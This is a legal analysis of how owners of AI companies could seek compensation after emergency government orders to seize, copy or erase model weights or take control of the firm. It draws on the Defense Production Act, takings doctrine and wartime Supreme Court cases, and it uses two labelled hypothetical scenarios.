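# Compensation and damages after irreversible emergency action against AI companies

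## What can be taken from an AI company, and how an owner can ask for money

When a government takes or destroys private property in an emergency, the owner can often ask for money afterward. In the United States, the main claim rests on the last clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Owners can bring other claims when officials broke the law or were careless, each with its own procedure and exceptions. Much of the case law dates from wars and concerns ships, coal mines, oil depots and factories.

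An AI company does not fit that case law easily, because its most valuable asset may be a file of model weights, the numbers that training sets in an AI model. Whoever holds the file can run the model, and anyone with access can copy or erase it in moments. A government could order the company to destroy a model it feared, or it could obtain a model it wanted by copying the file or putting its own people in charge of the firm. No judge can restore a file once its last copy is gone, so the owner can then only seek money.

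### What an emergency order could reach

Data centers are the most ordinary property involved. The government can occupy one, use it, and return it, and courts know how to calculate the rent. Many AI developers rent their computing from cloud companies, though, so the owner of a seized data center may be a cloud company with a separate claim.

The weights are harder to classify legally because it is unsettled whether copyright covers numbers that a machine produced. A company therefore protects its weights mainly as a trade secret. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Trade secret protection also covers a company's methods, including how it chose its training data, which settings worked, and which expensive experiments failed. Some of this information is written down, and much of it is in the staff's memory.

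An order can also take control of an AI company without taking any of its chips, leaving shareholders with the same shares in a company that someone else runs. Shareholders vote for directors, who appoint the executives who decide what a model may do and for whom. At some AI companies a foundation or a trust elects part of the board, which gives some of this power to people with little or no money at stake.

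These losses differ in how far a court could undo them. Erasure is final if it reaches every copy. A company that kept its code and data could train again, but that would take months of computing, during which competitors would have advanced. It would also produce a different model, because training normally starts from random numbers and small differences during the process change the result. If the order also covered the training data and the saved intermediate versions, the company would have to start over.

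Copying has the opposite problem, because it leaves an extra copy. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, warned that a leak or theft of a powerful system's weights could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond. They had foreign thieves in mind, but the same reasoning applies when an agency holds the extra copy. A court can order the agency to delete it, but nobody can prove that no other copy remains on a contractor's server.

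A judge can reinstate the old directors after a transfer of control, but can't undo what the new directors did in the meantime. They may have shared the company's methods with a rival, licensed the weights, or lost half the research staff.

### What the government can already order

Officials reach first for the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. Its main compulsory powers are in Title I. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that Title I does two things. It lets the president put a defense order first in a company's queue, which agencies do routinely. It also lets him require a company to accept a contract and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he thinks necessary. The government has made little use of that broader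 power since the Korean War, when it used it to ration aluminum and copper.

The president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Two other titles survive. Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII covers definitions and voluntary agreements with industry, which the president invoked for munitions production in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

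Ordinary use of the DPA seldom gives a company a claim for compensation, because a priority order is a purchase in which the company delivers and the government pays. The customers whose orders are delayed bear the loss. They can't recover it from the company, because section 707 of the act shields a firm from damages for obeying a DPA order, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

Title II of the original act gave the president a power of requisition, meaning a compulsory order to hand over property or its use, with just compensation to follow. Congress let that title lapse in 1953. The present Title I does not mention taking ownership of property or destroying it.

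Two older plant-seizure laws remain in force. Under section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the president can order goods that the armed forces need, and if the company refuses, he can take possession of its "plant, mine, or other facility" and run it. A provision of Title 10 of the United States Code, descended from the National Defense Act of 1916, gives a similar power over factories in time of war or when war is imminent. Both laws apply only after a company refuses, and both require the government to pay fair and just compensation. Congress wrote them for places that make things. A data center, unlike a file of weights, is plausibly a "facility," and an official who takes possession of it also gets the disks that store the weights.

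### The threat of February 2026 and the state of the law since

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had originally agreed to those limits, but in January Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

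The threat's legal strength depended on what the government wanted, and Rozenshtein separates two possibilities. If it wanted the same Claude without the contractual limits, it could argue that this was an existing product on new terms, and the broad wording of the allocation power supports that argument. Anthropic could answer that it sells nobody a Claude without limits, and a regulation lets companies refuse priority orders for items they don't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. If the government wanted Anthropic to retrain the model to remove the limits, the demand would look much more like one for a new product and would raise free-speech questions that no court has settled. Joel Dodge of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator told AP that the government had never used the act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service.

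The Pentagon didn't take any of this to court. Two days after the meeting, its spokesman dropped the DPA from the ultimatum and instead threatened to end the partnership and label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The department applied that label in March, and the company then fought it in court. Rozenshtein observes that Hegseth didn't need to win a lawsuit, only to make the threat credible. A company that gives in to a threat has signed a contract, so it would struggle to show afterward that the government took anything from it.

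The president has kept open the option of using the DPA on AI developers. Asked about it in June, he said he would consider it but wasn't sure he would have to (TASS, *Трамп допустил использование госконтроля над разработчиками ИИ*, in Russian). On September 14, after several AI executives had called for a slower pace of development, he wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", without naming a statute (Acharya and Jackson, *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, Reuters). Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, connected this claim to the DPA and reported experts' warnings that nobody had tested such tools against frontier models.

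Most of the DPA's powers expire on a fixed date unless Congress renews them, and recent renewals have been short. Congress missed the September 30, 2025 deadline and did not extend the act until November, when it set a new date of January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The Service's 2026 report of the same title shows that the annual defense bill then moved the date to September 30, 2026. A clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending measure, moved it to December 11, 2026. The president signed that measure on September 2. It had passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

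At the end of November, the December deadline still stood and Congress had no agreed plan for funding the government beyond it. The White House had suggested another stopgap to March 31, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. A further extension of the DPA would probably be attached to that measure or to the next defense bill. Section 707, which protects companies that obey DPA orders from liability, is one of four provisions that don't expire.

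In April the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a longer renewal, which would extend the act to September 2031, but the bill had no Senate companion in August. The bill would also confine priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That might end some everyday uses, but it would do little to hold back a president taking emergency action against an AI company, since the president declares national emergencies.

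### Two invented cases

In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models built from users' photos. Similar orders to other companies followed. These orders came from settlements over the misuse of personal data. No president is known to have used emergency powers to erase an AI model or replace an AI company's board, so this section uses two hypothetical cases.

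In the erasure example, a company has spent $2 billion training its newest model. A cyberattack shuts down hospitals in several states, and investigators suspect that the attackers are using stolen access to the model. The president declares a national emergency and signs an order, and the secretary of defense gives the company 24 hours to erase every copy of the weights, including backups and the copies at its cloud provider. The order cites the allocation power of the DPA and, in case that fails, the president's own powers under the Constitution. The company obeys while officials watch. It loses the model, its investors lose most of what the firm was worth, and customers lose the products they had built on the model. The government gains nothing it can use or sell. A month later, investigators conclude that the model had no part in the attack.

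The government's lawyers would reply with the doctrine of public necessity, under which no one has to pay for property destroyed to avert an imminent public danger. They would add that officials must act on what they know at the time.

In the control example, a different company refuses a Pentagon order for a version of its model without usage limits. The president invokes section 18 of the Selective Service Act. The secretary of defense takes possession of the company's offices and data centers, suspends its directors, and gives their powers to three administrators he chooses. The administrators dismiss the chief executive and hand the weights and the training methods to a defense contractor. The order has no end date. Shareholders keep their shares, which lose half their value. A foundation that elected two directors but owns no shares loses its only say in what the company does.

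The legal footing is doubtful here too, for a different reason. Section 18 covers possession of a facility and its operation. It has nothing in it about directors' votes, or about giving a company's secrets to another firm. (Governments also gain influence over companies by buying shares with the owners' agreement, as the United States did with Intel in 2025, and that is a separate matter.)

### Four ways to ask for money, and one way to stop the order

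Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States for money unless it has consented by statute. Congress has consented to some kinds of claims, which leaves an owner four routes.

- A claim for just compensation. The owner argues that the order was a taking, meaning an act that counts as acquiring private property, whether the government seized the property or regulated it so heavily that the owner in effect lost it. The suit goes forward under the Tucker Act, and the larger claims go to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington. The usual measure is fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller.
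- A claim for illegal exaction. The owner argues that the government obtained money or property in breach of a law, and asks for it back, also under the Tucker Act. This suits the erasure example badly, because the government received nothing that it could return.
- A tort claim against the government. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 Congress accepted liability for some wrongs by federal employees, with wide exceptions, among them one for decisions that involve policy judgment.
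- A suit against the official personally for breaking the Constitution, known as a *Bivens* claim after a Supreme Court case of 1971. The official can plead qualified immunity, which defeats the claim unless the right was already clearly established.

The routes conflict because an owner who asks for just compensation generally has to treat the order as authorized, while the other three claims depend on some official having done wrong. In both invented cases, the government's authority is the weakest part of its position, but an owner who proves that the government lacked authority may weaken the claim for just compensation, the only one of the four that the Constitution guarantees.

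An injunction differs from all of these because it is a court order to do or stop doing something, issued before or during the harm. To get one early, a party must usually show irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later payment could not put right. Rozenshtein, following the lawyer Charlie Bullock, expected that Anthropic would have complied with a formal DPA order under protest, since disobedience is a crime, and immediately asked for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

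Complying under protest is sensible advice for a priority order, because the company serves the Pentagon for a week and then a judge can end the arrangement. In the erasure example, complying means erasing the weights within 24 hours, and a judge who takes days to act is too late. The company can defy the order and risk prosecution if a court later upholds it, or obey and sue for the price of a model that no longer exists.

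## Compensation for property the government seizes and uses

An owner's claim to compensation is clearest when the government has taken useful property and used it. A Civil War case shows the basic rule. In 1863 and 1864, Union army supply officers in St. Louis and New Orleans ordered three steamboats into service as military transports. One order cited "imperative military necessity" and required the captain to stop loading freight and report at once. The owner, Russell, kept his own crews aboard and paid the running costs. He sued because he thought the army had paid him too little.

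In *United States v. Russell* (1871), the Supreme Court upheld a judgment of $41,355 for Russell, whose three boats the army had taken. The Court accepted that officers may seize private property in wartime if the danger is immediate and they have no other source of supply, and that an officer who does so is not a trespasser. The government must then pay in full, because the law treats such a seizure as an implied promise to pay. According to Chief Justice Casey's opinion in the Court of Claims, one boat had room for about 500 tons of freight and was about to earn two to three dollars per hundredweight when the army took it. A full load at those rates would have brought $20,000 to $30,000, so the judgment for all three boats equaled roughly one to two full loads.

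Russell nearly lost on jurisdiction, because in 1864 Congress had barred the Court of Claims from hearing any claim over the army's "destruction or appropriation" of property during the rebellion. His case survived only because the lower court found that the officers had meant to compel a service and pay for it, not to appropriate the boats. The Fifth Amendment applied throughout the war, but for a while many owners had no court in which to seek compensation under it. Congress could try to bar such claims again in another emergency, though judges today would probably scrutinize a statute that left no court able to hear a constitutional claim.

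### The steps of a claim

The Court of Federal Claims now hears the kinds of cases the old court heard. The Tucker Act (28 U.S.C. § 1491) covers claims founded on the Constitution, a federal statute, a regulation or a contract, but not claims "sounding in tort". The LSU Law Center's *The Tucker Act* lists the court's main types of cases as contract disputes, takings claims and tax refunds. An AI company with a takings claim would file it in this court.

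The company has to prove that it held property the Fifth Amendment protects and that the government took it. Whether model weights qualify is a hard question, and the claim also depends on the official having had legal authority. Under the U.S. Code's *Time for filing suit*, the company must file within six years of the date when the claim "first accrues", which can be earlier than an owner thinks. In *John R. Sand & Gravel Co. v. United States*, a company sued in May 2002 over a landfill cap and fences that the Environmental Protection Agency had built on the company's leased land. The Justice Department argued that the claim had accrued in the winter of 1992–1993, when the first fences went up. The Supreme Court ruled against the company in 2008, holding that judges must enforce the deadline even when the government's lawyers have stopped relying on it. An AI company that spent years negotiating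 with a friendly agency could therefore miss the deadline and lose its claim.

A judge decides the case without a jury. Either side can appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, which it can decline to do. In a takings suit, these courts normally award money rather than order the property returned.

Some famous wartime owners got juries because the government had first filed a condemnation suit, in which a judge granted it possession immediately and a jury later set the price. Under that procedure, a case is already open on the day of the seizure. When officials seize property by order, without going to court, the owner has to start the lawsuit, pay for it, and prove that a taking happened at all.

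### Appropriation and regulation

Courts use two tests for a taking, and the choice between them often decides the case. Under one, the government owes payment for property it appropriates outright, however good its reasons were. The leading cases on that rule mostly concerned land and buildings until the Supreme Court applied it to movable goods in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015).

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* concerned raisins. To steady the market, a federal committee required growers to hand over part of their crop free of charge, 47 percent in one year and 30 percent in the next. Marvin and Laura Horne refused and turned the government's trucks away. The government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, plus just over $200,000 for disobeying. Eight justices agreed that the demand for raisins was a taking, and the Hornes did not have to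 pay. Two law professors, Echeverria and Blumm (2016), describe the decision as an expansion of automatic, or per se, takings.

Two of the government's losing arguments bear on AI. The government argued that growers had not lost everything, because they kept a right to a share of any profit from the surrendered raisins. The Court answered that when the government physically takes property, it doesn't matter that the owner keeps something of value. The government also argued that growers had chosen to be in the raisin business and could have planted another crop. The Court replied that selling produce is an ordinary use of property, not a benefit the government grants. It distinguished *Monsanto*, where a company had submitted its trade secrets to get permission to sell pesticides.

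Officials could make that second argument again if Congress ever required licenses for AI models. They could demand a copy of the weights as a condition of the license, and they would argue that a powerful model is more like a pesticide than a raisin. They might well win, at least against a company that knew about the condition when it applied.

Regulation falls under a looser test, which the Court set out in *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower of more than fifty stories on top of it, and the Court held that the city owed nothing. Judges applying the test weigh three factors:

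- the economic effect of the rule on the owner
- how far it upsets expectations on which the owner had reasonably invested
- the character of the government's action, where something close to a physical invasion helps the owner and a general rule for the common good hurts

Owners seldom win under *Penn Central*, and an AI company would face an additional obstacle. In *Horne* the Supreme Court repeated an earlier warning that new regulation might make movable property "economically worthless". It also conceded that a ban on selling raisins could cost a grower as much as a seizure of them, but said that means matter under the Constitution as well as ends. The government can therefore keep a model off the market by forbidding its release and probably owe nothing. To run the model, it has to obtain it, and the stricter rule for seizures can then help the owner.

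### What the government pays for temporary use

In the Second World War the army often wanted a building for only a year or two, and courts had to set compensation for temporary use that the owner or tenant had not agreed to. In June 1942 the government condemned about 93,000 square feet of a Chicago warehouse that General Motors held on a twenty-year lease and used for car parts. The company cleared the space in eleven days. A jury awarded it $38,597.86 for the year, roughly 40 cents a square foot.

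General Motors still owed its own landlord about $40,000 for the same year. It had offered to prove moving costs of more than $46,000 and the loss of more than $31,000 in fixtures, but the trial judge refused to hear the evidence. In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945) the Supreme Court ordered a new trial. The Court held that the government owed the rent a long-term tenant would charge a short-term occupant who wanted the place empty, which would be higher to cover the tenant's move. The government also had to pay separately for the ruined fixtures, because they were property too. Otherwise officials could take any property a year at a time and pay only the rent for empty space.

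The Court did not extend compensation to lost goodwill or injury to the company's business. Under that rule, an AI company whose data center the army temporarily took over would receive rent that reflected the cost of clearing out the machines, plus the price of any equipment destroyed, but nothing for lost customers.

In November 1942 the army took over a family laundry's plant in Omaha, kept most of the 180 employees, and washed soldiers' uniforms there until March 1946. The family had no other plant, so it suspended its own business until the army left. A jury awarded rent of $70,000 a year, $252,000 in total, plus $45,776.03 for damage beyond ordinary wear. The family also wanted payment for its "trade routes", meaning its customer lists and its hold on those customers, which it said had become worthless by the time it got the building back. The lower courts refused because the army had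 no use for civilian customers.

In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the government owed compensation for the laundry's trade routes if the laundry could prove their value. The majority relied on a remark by Justice Holmes that courts should measure what the owner lost, not what the government gained. It reasoned that the laundry could not sensibly buy a second plant when it might get the first one back any year, so the occupation had shut down the business just as a promise not to compete would have.

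This is the most useful of the wartime cases for a technology company, but it has strict limits. The government owes only for value that could pass to a buyer, not for an owner's special attachment or unique need. An owner who proves title to a building is sure of some payment, but the owner of an intangible may get nothing without "solid evidence" that a buyer would pay for it. The ruling also concerned a temporary seizure. If the army had bought the plant outright and left the family free to reopen elsewhere, the government would have owed nothing for the routes.

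Justice Douglas, writing for the four dissenters, called that difference a mystery, because a permanent seizure does more damage to a business than a temporary one. The majority reasoned that an owner who has lost a building for good can move the business elsewhere, while one who expects the building back practically cannot. Neither side considered a company whose main asset would fit on a few disks.

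The third wartime question was who bears the losses when the government runs a business that loses money. In May 1943, the president ordered the seizure of most of the country's coal mines to avert a national strike. Managers had to agree to act as the government's agents, and each mine had to fly the American flag and post signs reading "United States Property!" The Pewee Coal Company lost $36,128.96 over roughly the next five months. The Court of Claims awarded it $2,241.26, the part of the loss that came from a wage increase recommended by the War Labor Board.

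The Supreme Court upheld that award by five votes to four in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), but without a majority opinion. Justice Black and three others thought that a government that takes over a business becomes its proprietor and must bear its losses, including any that the owner would have suffered anyway. Justice Stanley Reed, who cast the deciding vote, would charge the government only with losses that its own acts had caused. The four dissenters agreed that the mine had been seized but thought no compensation was due. Since Pewee had not appealed for the rest of its loss, Reed's narrower reason was enough to decide the case, and it is the safer guide to what an owner can expect.

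Time magazine reported that the ruling exposed the government to claims for millions of dollars, because officials had often granted raises at companies they had seized. Pewee won little, partly because it neither asked for a fair rent for the mine nor proved one. The same omission could hurt an AI company that was losing money before a seizure, because under Reed's rule it would have to separate the losses its new managers caused from those it would have made anyway.

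### Customers and partners

When the government seizes one company's output, another company that had contracted to buy it can suffer large losses. In 1917 the Omnia Commercial Company held a contract to buy 18,000 tons of steel plate from Allegheny Steel, at a price below the market, for delivery in 1918. Before the first delivery, the government requisitioned the mill's entire output for that year, told Allegheny not to honor the contract, and threatened to take over the whole plant if it tried. Omnia claimed a loss of $990,000.

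Omnia received no compensation. The lower court dismissed its suit without a trial, and the Supreme Court affirmed in *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923). The justices agreed that the contract was property under the Fifth Amendment, but held that the government had taken only the steel. The government never acquired Omnia's right to buy at the low price, and it would have owed Allegheny just compensation whatever Omnia had agreed to pay. The requisition had made the contract impossible to perform, but "frustration and appropriation are essentially different things," the Court wrote. The Court also worried that, because the government had taken over railroads, shipyards and telephone lines during the war, it would otherwise owe money on an "appalling number" of contracts.

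If an agency requisitioned all of an AI company's computing capacity, the hospitals, banks and software firms that had built products on its model would have no claim for compensation against the government. They could sue the company, but it would argue that the government had made it unlawful to perform its contracts, and section 707 of the Defense Production Act would protect it if the government had issued the order under that act.

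An AI company that rents its computing can also be in Omnia's position. If an agency commandeered the cloud provider's chips halfway through a training run, the compensation would go to the provider, and the developer would be left with a contract that no one will perform.

*Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States* (1924) is one of two later cases that show the limits of *Omnia*. The government requisitioned a half-built ship together with the benefit of the buyer's payments, plans and inspections. The Supreme Court held that the government had put itself in the buyer's place and so had taken the contract itself. A developer that had paid a year in advance for computing could make the same argument if an agency took over the reservation and benefited from the low price the developer had negotiated.

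The other case arose from the requisition of electric power at Niagara Falls in the First World War, which cut off the water power that a paper company held under a lease. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the company compensation because it had lost its own property, not just a supplier. By analogy, a partner that owns a share of the model would have a stronger claim than a customer that buys access to it. A partner with an exclusive license falls somewhere between, and the wording of the license would matter a good deal.

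A tenant can also lose its claim through the wording of its lease. Some leases have a clause that ends them automatically if the government condemns the building, and in *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946) the Supreme Court held that a tenant with such a clause could recover nothing. A developer that rents space in a data center may have agreed to one without much thought.

### Payment set by statute

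These suits are slow. The army took the first of Russell's boats in 1863, and the Supreme Court decided his case in 1871. Pewee waited from 1943 to 1951 for $2,241.26. Congress has sometimes tried to pay owners sooner by specifying the method of payment in the statute that authorizes the seizure.

Section 606 of title 47 of the U.S. Code, part of the Communications Act of 1934, lets the president take over wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war, and radio stations in a wider range of emergencies. The president determines just compensation and certifies the amount to Congress. An owner that rejects the amount receives 75 percent of it and can sue for the rest of what it is due. If the president sets $400 million for the use of a network and the owner thinks the use is worth $2 billion, the owner can accept the $400 million, or take $300 million and sue for the other $1.7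 billion. The court might decide that just compensation is less than $400 million, in which case the owner would have done better to accept the president's figure.

Payment is slower than it looks because Congress must first appropriate the money. The process under the Atomic Energy Act is quicker. Under *42 USC 2221*, the agency determines and pays the compensation for most property requisitioned under that act, and a dissatisfied owner again gets 75 percent of that amount and can sue.

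Congress has also fixed the method of calculating compensation for licensed power projects. Under section 809 of title 16 of the U.S. Code, the president can take over such a project to make munitions or for the safety of the United States. The owner then gets a reasonable peacetime profit and the cost of restoring the property. This formula avoids arguments about value, but it also denies the owner the high prices a war brings.

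None of these statutes was written for AI. Section 606 might reach the network equipment in a data center, and the government could try to stretch it to cover the rest. But the section lets the president close a facility as well as use it, and its payment clause covers only "use or control". A company whose servers the president had switched off could not rely on that clause and would have to seek compensation under the Fifth Amendment instead.

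### An agency that copies the weights

Suppose an intelligence agency orders a lab to hand over a copy of its newest model, then runs it on the agency's own computers for eighteen months. The lab keeps its own copy, its staff and its customers. Assume that a statute authorized the order and that the weights count as property.

The government would begin by denying that it took anything. In the *General Motors* case the Supreme Court defined a taking by what the owner is deprived of and not by what the government acquires, and here the lab still has everything it had before. The lab would answer that ownership includes the power to keep others out, which is most of what makes a trade secret worth having. It could also point to a passage on patents that the Supreme Court quoted with approval in *Horne*. A patent owner still has the patent after the government uses the invention, and the government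 owes compensation all the same. (Congress has given patent and copyright owners their own suit for such use, but it does not cover trade secrets.)

The lab has the stronger argument, though no court seems to have decided a case about a copied model. If a judge treated the order as regulation, the *Penn Central* factors would favor different sides. The economic effect would be small if no customer left. The lab's expectations would depend on what it had agreed to earlier, especially if it already sold to the Pentagon. The character of the act would favor the lab, since the agency took a product that it could have licensed.

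The six-year limit could matter more for a copied file than for a seized building, because an agency might copy the file without the owner noticing. In *Duncan v. United States*, the Federal Circuit threw out a claim about a land sale that the plaintiff had known of for ten years, and noted that she had not shown that the government concealed it. A lab that could prove concealment would therefore have a good argument that the six years had not started to run, but concealment by an intelligence agency would be hard to prove.

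Under *Kimball Laundry*, the measure of compensation is the rent that a willing user would have paid for the weights, even if they were worth as much after the eighteen months as before. The Supreme Court rejected measuring the loss by the change in the property's value because that could leave an owner with no payment for years of use. If comparable licenses cost $40 million a year, the lab would get $60 million plus interest. But it could not claim a share of what the model was worth to the agency, even if the model had prevented a war. The lab would also need solid evidence of the license price, and developers that sell access to a model while guarding the file itself may have no comparable deals to show.

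The eighteen-month period is also open to dispute, because the lab, unlike a laundry owner who can see the soldiers leave, has only the agency's assurance that it deleted the file. The lab could argue that the government had taken a permanent license and should pay for one.

The worst outcome for the lab would be a leak of the weights. If a contractor working for the agency carelessly let them onto the internet, the lab would lose its secret and perhaps its business, a loss far greater than the $60 million in rent. The government would reply that it had paid for a copy, and that a careless leak is a tort, which the Tucker Act does not cover.

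## Compensation for property the government destroys

Russell would probably have received nothing if the Union army had burned his steamboats to keep them from the Confederates instead of loading them with troops. American courts usually order payment when the government seizes property and uses it, and usually refuse when the government destroys property in an emergency. If the owner's loss is what counts, as in *General Motors*, the difference is hard to justify, because the owner loses the boats either way. Judges have defended it anyway, mostly by citing history, the cost to the public, and the need for officials to act fast.

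### The oil terminals at Manila

In December 1941 three oil companies, Caltex, Shell and Standard-Vacuum, had terminals in the Pandacan district of Manila. On December 12 the US Army posted a control officer there and began requisitioning much of the fuel, while the companies went on running the plants. On Christmas Day, with American troops retreating to the Bataan Peninsula, the army's chief engineer wrote to each company that the army had "requisitioned" its depot and would handle any destruction. The army made an engineer from one of the companies a first lieutenant and ordered him to prepare the demolition. Caltex's representatives insisted on a receipt and got one in pencil. The army finished blowing up the terminals on December 31, as Japanese troops were entering Manila.

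After the war the government paid for the petroleum and the transport equipment, including what the army had destroyed, but not for the terminals. The companies sued and won in the Court of Claims. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment, with two justices dissenting.

In *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.*, Chief Justice Vinson (1952) distinguished *Russell*, where the Court had promised full compensation in language broad enough to cover property destroyed in an emergency. He said that language was broader than the facts of *Russell*, in which the army had wanted steamboats for its own use. In Manila the army destroyed the terminals only to keep them from the enemy. The companies stressed that the army had singled out their property, requisitioned it by letter and controlled it for days before the explosion. Vinson thought these points did not decide the case, since the "requisition"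 was just an order to clear a site the army was about to demolish. He added that the companies would certainly have had no claim if the army had retreated first and destroyed the terminals afterward, and he thought acting sooner made no legal difference.

In a footnote, Vinson repeated an old story about the Great Fire of London in 1666. The Lord Mayor refused to order the demolition of forty wooden houses for fear that their owners would sue him for trespass, and half the city burned. The story is a good reason to protect officials from personal lawsuits but a weaker one to protect the treasury, because a mayor who knew that the city would pay for the houses would have had less cause to hesitate.

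Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, agreed that the army had the right to destroy the terminals. But it had destroyed them to help win the war, not because they were a public nuisance. Douglas thought this appropriated them as clearly as if the army had requisitioned food or animals. He thought the public purse should bear the loss whenever the government used one person's property for the war effort. Black quoted this principle in a 1969 dissent, when the Court denied compensation for buildings damaged in riots in the Panama Canal Zone (the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Board of Young Men's Christian Assns. v. United States*).

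The payment for the fuel fits Douglas's view better than Vinson's, since the army destroyed the fuel and the terminals in the same operation for the same reason. But the government never conceded that the Constitution required it to pay for either. Vinson also left later judges a lot of discretion, writing that no rigid rules separate losses that deserve compensation from those that don't.

### How a railroad's victory became a rule against owners

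Vinson took his rule from a case that the property owner, the Pacific Railroad, had won. In October 1864 a Confederate army invaded Missouri, and the two sides destroyed thirteen bridges on the railroad's lines, some of them on the orders of Union commanders trying to slow the invasion. The government rebuilt four at a cost of $181,548.89. When it later owed the railroad $136,196.98 for carrying passengers and freight, it refused to pay, arguing that the railroad owed it more than that for the bridges.

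In *United States v. Pacific Railroad* (1887), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the railroad, holding that an owner doesn't have to pay for works that the army builds for its own purposes. Justice Field's opinion also explained at length that the railroad could not have claimed compensation for the burned bridges, although no one had asked the Court to decide that. In 1952 Vinson acknowledged that this passage may have gone beyond the questions at issue, but he adopted it as law.

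Field's evidence was mostly claims that Congress had refused to pay. They included one for a house in Charlestown, Massachusetts, that an American general burned in 1776, and one for a Louisiana plantation that the militia flooded during the British invasion of 1814–15. In 1872 both houses voted to pay J. Milton Best, a loyal citizen of Paducah, Kentucky, whose home the Union commander had burned to deny it to Confederate sharpshooters, but President Grant vetoed the bill. He wrote that if a government pays in such a case, "it is a matter of bounty rather than of strict legal right."

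Field also relied on Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century Swiss writer on international law, who warned that paying for all war damage would exhaust the public finances. According to Field's summary, Vattel excused the state from paying for accidents, such as artillery damage to a town under attack, but thought it should pay for property it deliberately destroys as a precaution, including a storehouse the enemy might use. Under that rule, the oil companies at Manila would have had a good claim.

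### A factory in Khartoum

In August 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, President Clinton ordered a missile strike on a Sudanese factory that he said was making an ingredient for nerve gas. Its owner, Salah Idris, a Sudanese-born Saudi banker, had bought shares in the company for $18 million five months earlier. Idris said that the factory made medicines, that neither he nor the company had any link to al-Qaeda, and that the United States owed $50 million.

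In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States*, Judge Clevenger (2004) explained that the government owes nothing for destroying enemy property, and that the Constitution lets the president decide which foreign-owned property abroad belongs to the enemy. Courts had no role in setting even minimal standards for the intelligence behind that decision, so the court never decided what the factory made. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2005.

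An American AI company is in a much better position than Idris. The ruling concerned a foreign national's property abroad, and Clevenger wrote that the government can't escape the Takings Clause by having soldiers do what a civilian agency would have to pay for. The Congressional Research Service (2001) noted that owners have won claims over physical seizures within the United States, even in wartime. A company that kept copies of its weights in a data center abroad would still be an American owner, and the Service's *Federal Responses to International Conflict and Terrorism* describes the property of US citizens as having the strongest protection.

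The government had also argued that Idris was really accusing the president of negligence, a tort, which the Tucker Act does not cover. Clevenger rejected this because an owner can claim compensation for a taking whether or not the government also acted wrongfully, as long as the act was authorized.

### Fires, trees and the demand for a real emergency

The peacetime doctrine of public necessity developed from cases about fires. In *Bowditch v. Boston* (1879), the Supreme Court denied payment to the owner of a building that firefighters had demolished to stop a fire from spreading. By the time of the Manila case, lawyers could cite many such decisions, and government lawyers had begun to treat "necessity" as covering almost anything done in a crisis.

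The Federal Circuit rejected that reading in 2013. In the summer of 2008, while wildfires burned in California's Shasta-Trinity National Forest, the Forest Service lit its own fires on and beside private timberland to burn off fuel. Those fires destroyed 1,782 acres of timber worth about $6.6 million. The owners said the wildfire would never have reached their land, but the trial judge dismissed their suit because the government had been fighting a fire.

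In *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States*, Judge Benson (2013) reinstated the owners' claim for compensation. He held that the government must show an actual emergency, an imminent danger, and a response that was actually necessary. Only about 2 percent of the forest was burning, and the owners were entitled to learn why the government had burned their trees instead of its own. He wrote that it would be "a remarkable thing" if the government could take a citizen's property without payment when using its own would have worked as well.

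The owners had won only the right to continue their suit. In *TrinCo Investment Company et al v. USA* (2017), nine years after the fires, the Court of Federal Claims judge refused to decide the case without a trial. According to a summary by Midpage, a legal research service, the two sides still disputed how close the danger was, whether the government's fires were necessary, and which acres they had burned. In another wildfire suit, a group of ranches lost because they could not prove that the government's actions had caused their losses, so the judge did not rule on necessity.

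The government has a different argument when the property is the source of harm. Red cedar trees can carry a fungus that does them little damage but ruins nearby apple orchards. Virginia, where apples were an important business, passed a law allowing its state entomologist to order the felling of infected cedars within two miles of an orchard. The Supreme Court upheld one of those orders without dissent in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). The owners received $100 toward the cost of cutting their trees and could keep the wood, but got nothing for the value of the standing trees. The Court reasoned that doing nothing would have sacrificed the orchards, so the state had to choose between two kinds of property and could prefer the more valuable kind.

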